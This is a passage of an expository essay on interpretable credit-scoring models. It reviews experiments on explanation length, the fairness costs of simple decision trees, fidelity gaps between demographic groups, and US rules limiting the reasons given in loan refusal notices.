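People can follow a model's steps and still use it badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The smaller of their two models was

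price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The larger model added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw its prediction without the formula. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

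In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. This is good evidence that extra size can make a transparent model harder to use. It doesn't show where the difficulty begins, since nobody tested three to seven features. Some of the difficulty may also come from the particular features. For example, the larger formula subtracted money for each extra room, which may have looked like an error.

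The small formula didn't lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, even though in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model.

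To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values the apartment at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw a formula corrected this inflated price less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

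In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when they got no warning, but the warning left no significant difference between the groups.

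The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. A lender that wants staff to catch bad predictions may therefore do better to flag unusual applicants, or ask staff for their own view first, than to remove questions from its tree.

A visible formula is still useful to someone looking for faults in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing its large weight on bathrooms. An analyst with time to study a model can find such a problem the same way, but a person working through one case after another may overlook it.

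### Why people sometimes prefer longer rules

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish a comprehensible model, which people can apply to new cases without mistakes, from a plausible one, which they are likely to accept. They showed people pairs of rules that were about equally general and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the first rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the second did so if it had a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

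People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, with correlations between length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20 respectively. The correlation was close to zero for traffic accidents and films, so people did not tend to prefer shorter rules on any of the four topics.

Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and someone who reads a rule that way may think each extra condition makes it cover more cases. The researchers repeated the test with people who had shown they understood that every condition must hold. The preference disappeared for rules about cities, but the correlation for rules about mushrooms was still 0.28. The longer mushroom rules may have sounded more like a proper description of a mushroom.

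In another experiment, they told people how many films each rule covered and what percentage it got right. People preferred rules with higher percentages but ignored the number of films. In the lending example, splits A and B both isolate groups with a default rate of 40 per cent, so readers would probably find them equally convincing, although 40 applicants are much stronger evidence than 10. Asking readers which splits look right therefore can't replace a growth rule.

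Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, asked 100 students which models were easier to understand. The students favoured larger models on labour conditions, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller ones on contact lenses. A short rule can be easy to apply but leave out facts that an expert expects to see. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a list of weights for every attribute.

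Preferences also vary by profession. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, showed 36 people simplified versions of a loan model and a fraud model. The researchers cut the loan model from 42 features to seven. Participants saw it as an equation, as a rule giving only the direction of each effect ("income is high"), as a scorecard and as a simple count of warning signs. The table compares the choices of 14 people from finance and risk with those of 20 AI researchers, for both models together. The last column shows a score for how well each version of the loan model picks out defaulters. Random guessing would score about 0.10.

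| Version | Finance and risk | AI researchers | Score on loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 14% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Directions only | 57% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Scorecard or count | 29% | 72% | 0.33 or 0.30 |

The formats the AI researchers liked best were by far the least accurate. The researchers hadn't been told this, but a lender that chose a format by polling people's preferences could make the same mistake. The scores might improve with better thresholds, since Lumadjeng and colleagues simply split most features at the median.

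Between 92 and 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. This shows that people can read a seven-part rule, but the test was easy. The finance group's favourite doesn't define a high income, so readers couldn't use it to work out a decision even if they passed the test. The study also measured people's stated preferences rather than how they handled real loans.

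### Depth five, seven items and other limits

These experiments give no specific support for limiting trees to a depth of five. Piltaver and colleagues found in 2016 that more complex trees were harder to use, which supports some limit on size. But depth may be a poor way to set that limit, because people in the study by Zhou and colleagues preferred deeper trees when the number of leaves was the same.

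The figure of seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a group of smaller ones, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA are only three items to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) raises the same problem for explanations, whose basic units might be single features, combinations of features or whole examples. A limit of seven is therefore vague until the lender decides which of these to count.

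Miller's limit also concerns memory, and a reader doesn't have to memorise a rule list that stays on the page. Lage and colleagues' participants used sets of ten lines without a significant loss of accuracy. A limit near seven makes more sense for a points score that a doctor has to remember at the bedside.

The ten or so rules that Angelino and colleagues allow are within the range people have managed in these tests. But ten lines was the longest set Lage and colleagues tried, so their results can't show whether an eleventh would be too many. People were much better at predicting the output of a weighted sum when it had two features than when it had eight.

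The experiments support an extra penalty for new concepts more strongly than they support any particular cap on size. A lender that needs a cap could test trees with, for example, 4, 8 and 16 leaves on its own loan officers, planting some wrong predictions among the cases. It should record both how many of the wrong predictions the officers catch and how easy they find each tree, because a tree that they find easy may not help them notice when it is wrong.

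## Which patterns and which people does a small explanation leave out?

A short tree has few leaves, so many people share a leaf with others unlike them. The growth rules determine which groups get their own leaf. In an example with 1,000 loan applicants, two splits each isolate a group with a default rate of 40 per cent, but split A isolates 40 people and split B isolates 10.

| Growth rule | Split A | Split B |
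|---|---|---|
| Errors, with any price per leaf | no | no |
| MDL pruning that counts errors | no | no |
| Quinlan and Rivest's code without the second default class | no | no |
| VFDT, by Hoeffding's inequality or the tie threshold | no | no |
| Betting test, shared by 30 attributes | no | no |
| Dynamic Model Tree threshold, constant leaves | no | no |
| Errors, missed defaults counting four times, λ = 0.01 | yes | no |
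| BIC | yes | no |
| Quinlan and Rivest's code | yes | no |
| Code with a probability for each leaf | yes | no |
| Exact p-value, corrected for 30 attributes | yes | no |
| Chi-squared p-value, corrected for 30 attributes | yes | yes |
| Exact p-value, uncorrected | yes | yes |
| Quinlan and Rivest's code, exceptions counting twice | yes | yes |
| Ranking (AUC), λ = 0.01 | yes | yes |
| AIC | yes | yes |

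No rule accepts B and rejects A, because A's gain is about four times as large and the penalty for an extra leaf is the same. A smaller group can match a larger group's gain only by being more unusual. Under Quinlan and Rivest's code, these are the fewest defaults a group needs to get its own leaf.

| People isolated | Defaults needed | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
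| 40 | 13 | 33% |
| 200 | 36 | 18% |

Quinlan and Rivest accepted that their method leaves out dependencies that are weak or appear in only a few cases. Describing these would take more bits than it saves. A fixed penalty of λ errors per leaf is stricter still, since a group with fewer than λ cases can't get its own leaf, however unusual it is.

Sharing a leaf can help or harm the people in a small group. Split B's ten applicants benefit, because the lender treats each of them as having a 10 per cent risk of default. But suppose another leaf holds 1,000 people with a default rate of 40 per cent, and ten of them belong to a group in which only one in ten defaults. At the earlier profit figures, the lender should refuse anybody whose risk is above 20 per cent, so it refuses all 1,000. Isolating the ten would save at most 3.3 bits but add 7.9 bits to the tree, so they stay in the leaf and get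 no loan.

### How merging people can create bias

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) examines how such mergers affect a disadvantaged group. In its model, a lender or college ranks applicants and accepts the top share. Each applicant has a list of yes/no features, x, and a true value, f(x), such as the probability of repaying a loan. Two applicants with the same features have the same true value, regardless of group.

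The disadvantage lies in how often each group has the features that lead to a high value. Whenever f(x) is greater than f(x′), the model requires

advantaged with x ÷ disadvantaged with x > advantaged with x′ ÷ disadvantaged with x′,

where each term is a share of the population. The advantaged group's representation therefore rises at every step up in value.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes some features and ignores the rest, like a leaf in a decision tree. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average true value as their score. At least one cell must combine people with different true values, since otherwise the rule would lose no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity, the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

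For example, suppose a leaf holds 100 people from each group. Those with savings repay with probability 0.9 and those without repay with probability 0.5, but the tree has no room for a question about savings. In the advantaged group 80 people have savings, and in the disadvantaged group 40 do. The averages are

advantaged: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

disadvantaged: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

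Group membership is a useful clue when the lender doesn't ask about savings, but it would add no information if the lender knew about them. For each of four ways of choosing borrowers, the table gives the borrowers' average true value and then the share from the disadvantaged group.

| Rule | 40 loans | 100 loans |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf for everybody | 0.74; 50% | 0.74; 50% |
| A leaf for each group | 0.82; 0% | 0.82; 0% |
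| Disadvantaged people with savings first, then everybody else | 0.90; 100% | 0.78; 63% |
| People with savings first, whatever their group | 0.90; 33% | 0.90; 33% |

The second row illustrates one of the two theorems. If a simple rule ignores group membership, dividing its cells by group makes it more efficient and less equitable. The proof shows that the disadvantage condition holds inside every mixed cell, so the advantaged people there always have the higher average. Dividing the cell moves them up the ranking and the disadvantaged people down. A lender that cares only about profit therefore gains a reason to discriminate that it wouldn't have with the full set of features.

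The other theorem is that every simple rule is strictly improvable. Some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable however many people the lender admits, and is better on both counts for some number of loans. In the table, the third row improves on the first in this way. The proof constructs a better rule by moving a few people out of their cells:

- If a cell's disadvantaged members include every combination of features found among its advantaged members, the best of the disadvantaged members move up.
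- If the advantaged members have the wider range of features, the worst of them move down.
- If no cell combines people of different values from both groups, some advantaged applicant must outrank a disadvantaged applicant with the same features. Moving one or both of them corrects this.

Sometimes only some of the people with identical features can move, so the better rule has to choose among them at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which every strict improvement uses such a lottery. A lender might find the lottery hard to defend to the applicants who lost.

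They also consider a budget of a single variable. Suppose that applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three features, and that each feature occurs in 90 per cent of an advantaged group and 10 per cent of a disadvantaged one. The groups are the same size, and the lender admits half of all applicants. If the lender sees only one feature, 91 per cent of the people it admits are qualified. If it sees only group membership, 97.2 per cent are qualified, but it rejects every disadvantaged applicant. Membership remains the better choice as long as each feature occurs in more than about 71 per cent of the advantaged group and less than 29 per cent of the disadvantaged group. A cap on the number of variables can therefore give a lender reason to select by group membership, even though membership is not part of what makes an applicant qualified.

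Hiring provides some evidence of this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after local laws barred employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race as a substitute.

### How far the theorems apply

The theorems prove that a better rule exists, but they don't give a lender a reason to choose it, so they don't show that a longer tree would be fairer in practice. A lender with room for one more question would probably ask about savings and use the fourth rule in the table. That rule is more accurate than a single leaf, but it cuts the disadvantaged group's share of loans from 50 to 33 per cent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that ranking people by their true value can be less equitable than a simple rule.

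The third rule also puts disadvantaged people with savings ahead of equally reliable people from the other group. The law may forbid this when the groups are races or sexes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could be regions or types of school, which some admissions offices already take into account. They add that lawmakers should know the downsides of a ban.

Measuring equity as a share of loans also hides who gains within the disadvantaged group. When the lender makes 100 loans from the single leaf, a disadvantaged person with savings has a 50 per cent chance of getting one. Under the fourth rule that chance is 83 per cent, but disadvantaged people without savings get no loans. The short tree therefore harms the strongest members of the group and helps the weakest. The theorems don't settle which of these effects matters more for fairness.

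The disadvantage condition is also demanding, because it requires more than a lower average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once we divide people by another feature. The advantaged group has the higher average value overall (0.182 against 0.174), but the disadvantaged group has the higher average both among people with that feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). In this case, dividing these cells by group helps the disadvantaged group and improves efficiency.

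The model also assumes that the lender knows every true value. A real lender estimates them from past loans, and the people it would need to move may be too few for a reliable estimate. The theorems cover rules that sort people into cells, such as trees, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave weighted sums as an open question. The effect on group membership is probably the more important result for lenders, because it follows directly from leaving out a feature that one group has less often.

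### Fidelity for each group

A surrogate can describe a model well for most people and badly for a few. A surrogate with a single leaf, "accept", has a fidelity of 96 per cent to the earlier model that refuses only split A's 40 applicants. Its fidelity among those 40 alone, called its subgroup fidelity, is zero.

If overall fidelity is F, a group that makes up a share s of the applicants is sure only of

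1 − (1 − F) ÷ s.

If an explanation has 96 per cent fidelity overall, its fidelity must be at least 80 per cent for a group that makes up a fifth of applicants and at least 60 per cent for one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 4 per cent or less, the explanation could disagree with the model on every member.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies between groups in four data sets. They trained a neural network on each data set, then explained it using methods that included LIME and a small decision tree. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the worst-served group's fidelity fell below the average.

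| Prediction | People | Groups | LIME | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex (2) | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (5) | 21.4 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Race (2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Average fidelity was above 85 per cent throughout, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed the large gaps. The bar exam figures are less certain than the others because the test set had only about 2,000 people in five groups and LIME's gap varied considerably between runs.

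The worst-served group can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the worse-served group was 6.9 points below the average. Both figures can be right only if that group makes up about two thirds of the people, which in this data set means the men.

The gaps grew when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP and LIME to fewer features. SHAP, which also explains a prediction by giving each feature a weight, had no gap when it used every feature, because its weights then add up to the model's exact output. The pattern was less regular for surrogates of a whole model, though small trees also sometimes had larger gaps with fewer features.

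A surrogate whose errors differ between groups can mislead someone who uses it to check for discrimination. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of both men and women, while its surrogate approves 60 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women. The surrogate shows a 10-point bias that the model doesn't have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this false difference always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where wrong approvals count as +1 and wrong refusals as −1. Opposite errors cancel, so a surrogate can match the model's approval rates and still be wrong about many individuals.

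Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on data about credit, school grades and reoffending. They kept the five features that an explanation ranked highest unchanged, slightly changed the others, and measured how far the model's prediction moved. A large change in the prediction means the explanation left out something important. The results differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, seven of them involving neural networks.

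Across all the measures of quality, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, when about eight would be expected by chance. Many of the comparisons share the same data and models, so the 30 results are not independent, but they suggest that gaps are common without being universal.

Dai and colleagues also found that explanations were significantly longer for one group than for the other in 11 of 36 comparisons. They don't regard this as unfair in itself, because the model may use more information about some people. Forcing the explanations to be equally short could reduce fidelity for the group that needs more reasons. The same problem arises when a lender gives each applicant at most four reasons. If the lender refuses one applicant for two reasons and another for seven, the first is told both reasons, but the second is told only four of the seven.

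Such gaps could affect decisions. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that relies on an irrelevant detail, such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but not for women, doctors will overrule the model's mistakes about men but trust those about women. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated law-school admissions and estimated that fidelity gaps could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. It is plausible that these gaps lead to more wrong decisions, but the number depends on behaviour taken from a study of a different task.

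### Where the gaps come from

Group size seems to be only part of the cause. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used artificial data to vary one factor at a time. Gaps in LIME's fidelity grew when the training data omitted part of the disadvantaged group's range, when a feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked an important feature. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. They also varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, but don't list it among the factors that widened the gaps.

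Short explanations have particular trouble with a feature whose effect differs between groups. If a long time in one job lowers the risk for most applicants but means little for seasonal workers, a surrogate with room for only one statement about jobs will usually describe the effect for the majority.

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, study hybrid models, which give some people a readable decision based on short rules and send the rest to an unreadable model. One example predicts reoffending with three rules and a random forest. Two rules cover people aged 30 or over and the third covers people aged 24 to 30, so the forest handles everyone under 24.

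Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure the share of each group that a hybrid model's rules cover, then compare the highest share with the lowest. In real data, they found substantial gaps when the rules and the rest of the model each handled many cases. They also found that equally good hybrids could apply rules to different people, so whether a particular person receives a readable decision may depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

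Even if explanations were equally faithful for everyone, some people might not be able to use them. In their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that groups should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and note that no existing measure tests this. For example, two applicants might receive equally faithful explanations full of financial terms that only one of them knows.

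### What a long explanation hides

Longer explanations have their own risks. Suppose a surrogate model is a list of 40 rules, and the thirty-first refuses everybody from one neighbourhood. The list is more faithful than a short one that omits this rule, but a reader who stops after ten rules won't learn about it. Similarly, an applicant who receives 30 weighted reasons can miss the one that decided the case.

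There is limited evidence that length itself hides problems. In the apartment-price experiments, the number of features in the formula had no strong effect on whether people caught its mistakes. The form of an explanation may matter as much as its length. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 people in which some styles of explanation were better at revealing unfairness throughout a model and others at revealing unfair treatment in a particular case. People might therefore notice an unfair rule about a small group more easily in an explanation of one refusal than in a long description of the whole model.

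A longer model can also contain false patterns. Quinlan and Rivest warn that a tree with no errors on its training data may reflect accidents in those data. The risk is greater for small groups, because a search through 30 attributes can easily turn up a split like B by chance. A lender that accepts every such split may refuse ten ordinary applicants because a few earlier ones happened to default. A stricter growth rule protects those ten applicants.

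This danger is smaller for a surrogate. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on luck, but a fixed model always gives the same answer for the same application. If it refuses 40 people, those refusals aren't due to luck, and the analyst only has to check that the surrogate's question also predicts the model's answers for other applicants. Giving a small group its own leaf is therefore easier to justify in a surrogate than in a model trained on repayment records.

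### Setting a minimum for each group

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum fidelity for every group as well as overall. For the model that refuses split A's applicants, a minimum of 80 per cent would rule out the surrogate with one leaf, but a surrogate with two leaves would meet it.

Meeting the minimum usually takes more leaves than that. Suppose the model refuses ten groups of ten people each. A single leaf that approves everyone has an overall fidelity of 90 per cent but a fidelity of zero for each of the ten groups. If no question covers two groups at once, meeting the minimum could take eleven leaves, more than a lender with a cap of eight would allow. The number of groups can also grow quickly when categories overlap. Five yes/no characteristics define 32 combinations, and Balagopalan and colleagues left such combinations out of their study because the samples were too small.

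Even if the cap is fixed, the lender can change how the tree uses its leaves. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the model about 60 of the 500 people in one group and all 40 in another, and there is room for only one more question.

| Question added | Overall fidelity | Group of 500 | Group of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the 60 | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Corrects the 40 | 94% | 88% | 100% |

An ordinary training program would correct the 60. One that maximises fidelity for the worst-served group would correct the 40, leaving overall fidelity two points lower. That seems the better choice here, since the first surrogate is wrong about everyone in the small group. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group when requiring equal fidelity would make explanations worse for everybody.

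Giving small groups extra weight has a similar effect. The earlier group of 900 among 100,000 applicants was too small for a leaf at λ = 0.01. If each of the 900 counts twice, the group makes up 1.8 per cent of the total weight and can get a leaf. The lender has to decide in advance which groups should get extra weight, because weighting everybody equally leaves each group's share the same.

Retraining the explanation has had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases that a first version of LIME's explanation got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. Training small trees on equal numbers from each group mostly made no significant difference, and in one case widened the gap substantially. For hybrid models, Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited how much rule coverage could differ between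 groups, which greatly reduced that difference with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. However, according to the survey *SoK* (2023), searching for the best readable model under fairness constraints is often slow and hard to extend to large problems.

A minimum is also hard to check in a small group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the variance of a group's average score is the variance of individual scores divided by the number of people. If a surrogate's true fidelity for a group is 90 per cent, the standard error is about 9.5 points with ten people and 0.95 with 1,000. With ten people, the surrogate has a 35 per cent chance of matching the model for all of them and appearing perfect.

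A lender can reduce this uncertainty more easily for fidelity than for accuracy. It has to wait for more people in the group to repay or default before it can measure accuracy, but it can measure fidelity straight away by running the model and the surrogate on more applications, including realistic invented ones. If the surrogate still falls below the minimum and the tree has no room for another leaf, the lender can at least name the group beside the tree and warn readers not to rely on the tree for those applicants.

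## What limits on explanation length do existing rules set?

A US lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require reasons, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Neither sets a maximum number of reasons. The familiar figure of four comes from official advice about the regulation, though a separate law on credit scores does set a cap of four or five.

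### Four reasons, but no principal reason left out

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, publishes a commentary on how to comply with it. The section on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't require lenders to give any particular number of reasons, but states that naming more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

The CFPB is stricter about omissions. A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. This applies even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan.

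Suppose seven factors contributed about equally to a refusal. If all seven are principal reasons, the lender has to name them all, because the limit of four is only advice. But the CFPB doesn't specify how much a factor must contribute to be a principal reason. A lender with room for four on its form can argue that only the top four are principal, though they account for about 57 per cent of the applicant's shortfall.

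The reasons a lender gives must be specific, so it can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. The reasons must also accurately describe what the lender considered, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Four short phrases can therefore satisfy the accuracy rule, and nobody has to measure their fidelity to the lender's model.

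### Where the figure of four came from

Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit in order to discourage discrimination and to show rejected applicants where their credit was weak. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's newsletter for banks, Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a 1976 Senate report on these two purposes. The quoted passage gives three examples of useful reasons (a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt) but doesn't specify how many reasons a lender should give.

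The commentary on Regulation B included the remark about four reasons by 1999. That year the Federal Reserve Board, which was then responsible for the regulation, proposed a change for lenders that combine a scoring system with an employee's judgement. In some of these cases, refusal notices would have to give reasons from both stages. Critics objected in a letter on the website of The Multiracial Activist (1999). They treated the remark as binding and argued that it made the change unworkable.

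The Federal Reserve Board (2003) made the change anyway, for applicants whose scores fall in a "gray band" between passing and failing. It applied the figure of four to both stages together, so even if the scoring system supplies four reasons and the employee three more, the advice is still that more than four are unlikely to help. The Board argued that applicants would learn from the scoring-stage reasons why their score hadn't passed, but it gave no evidence that a fifth reason would be unhelpful. None of the earlier experiments on readers compared refusal notices of different lengths, so the figure seems to rest on officials' judgement.

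### Key factors in a credit score

When a lender uses a credit score in deciding to refuse someone credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The cap is four factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). Congress added this duty to refusal notices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

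Commenters disagreed about the cap when the Federal Reserve Board updated its model notices in 2011. The Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* records that several industry commenters wanted to list only factors with a substantial effect, because they thought a list of four or five would be expensive for lenders and confusing for applicants. Another commenter wanted lenders to disclose every factor. The Board replied that the statute requires lenders to disclose the top four or five, however small their effect.

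The FCRA cap leaves some factors out when seven are equally important, but a fixed number can also make the list too long. Suppose a lender relies entirely on a score, and inquiries play no part in it. One factor lowered the applicant's score by 60 points, and four others lowered it by 3, 2, 1 and 1. The FCRA list has four factors, three of which hardly mattered. Under Regulation B, the lender could reasonably give one principal reason.

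Neither list replaces the other, so a letter could give nine items, four reasons for the refusal and five factors behind the score, without exceeding either limit. Some applicants see only the score factors at first, because a lender may tell them of their right to ask for the reasons instead of stating them, but must still send the score and its key factors straight away. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

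### The law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Starting in 2022, the CFPB issued guidance confirming that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the CFPB withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, the regulation or the commentary, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to name its principal reasons.

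In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes. The main one removes disparate impact liability, under which a lender could break the rules with a policy that unintentionally harmed a protected group. The others narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and add conditions for special credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

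Refusal notices are a poor way to find disparate impact, because each covers one applicant and the harm shows up only in comparisons between groups. They work better for discouraging disparate treatment, but only if they are accurate. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocent reason.

### Which factors get named

The CFPB lets lenders choose how to select reasons, as long as the results are substantially similar to those of one of two example methods. Both methods select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The first uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

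Here is an invented points score with a pass mark of 100, for an applicant who scored 65.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, everyone | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 10 | 24 | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| Time in job | 8 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 14 | 30 | 2 | 18 |
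| Savings | 15 | 12 | 17 | none | 2 |

The choice of method matters most when the notice is short. A notice with two reasons would list debt and time in job under the first method, but payment record and credit history under the second. With three reasons, the lists have two in common. With four, they contain the same reasons in a different order, although credit history accounts for only 2 points under the first method.

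Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with people close to the pass mark. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused them, and a comparison with much stronger applicants may draw attention to weaknesses that wouldn't have prevented approval.

They apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for more complex models, and that the bank later tried to patent. It works in four steps:

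1. Group related attributes into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Change the reference profile into the applicant's, one factor at a time, and record how much each change raises the predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds). Repeat this for every possible order and average the results for each factor.
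4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The grouping in the first step affects how much an explanation limited to four reasons can cover. If a lender sorts its 30 attributes into six factors, four reasons can cover most of the model, but each reason tells the applicant less about what to fix. For the second step, the Wells Fargo researchers use a favourable reference profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile of each attribute. Shanklin and colleagues would prefer a reference close to the borderline, which the procedure also allows.

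### Two factors that matter only together

The averaging in the third step, called Baseline Shapley or B-Shap, divides the effect of factors that work in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Delinquency, or late payment, adds 3 by itself, and inquiries add 2.5.

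The whole increase of 4 occurs when the later of the first two factors changes. Each of these two factors changes after the other in half of the possible orders, so each produces an average increase of 2.

| Factor | B-Shap average | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

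A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting the credit history or the utilisation figure would help the applicant more. If the predicted log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting either of those two would be enough for approval, while correcting only delinquency or only inquiries would not. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's credit report were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

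A three-reason notice would have room for only one of credit history and utilisation, and the choice would be arbitrary because they are tied. A four-reason notice would list all four factors unless others had larger averages. Two more factors with averages of 2.2, for example, would push both credit history and utilisation off the list again.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would only partly solve the problem. A two-reason notice would then list credit history and utilisation, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, the same as correcting either one alone. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5, and correcting the best pair, delinquency and either credit history or utilisation, lowers them by 7. A good list of two reasons therefore depends on whether the applicant is likely to correct one factor or both.

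Shanklin and colleagues raise another objection. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor has zero effect by this measure, even though together they cause the whole penalty. B-Shap would divide the penalty between them. They don't propose a replacement for B-Shap, but argue that a lender should have to justify using its averages to decide which reasons are principal. That seems right, because the ban on omitting principal reasons has little effect if the ranking method can make an important reason look minor.

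Even the four-reason notice doesn't include the fact that correcting either the credit history or the utilisation figure would remove the joint effect. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how factors combine. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, some teams at an October 2020 CFPB event on redesigning the notices proposed telling people how to improve their chances next time. Such advice could help applicants more than a fifth reason would.

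### Why a minimum fidelity is hard to write into a rule

A regulator could try to prevent such omissions by requiring the named reasons to reach a minimum fidelity. It would first have to choose a measure of fidelity, and Shanklin and colleagues show that reasonable measures can disagree even about explanations of the same length.

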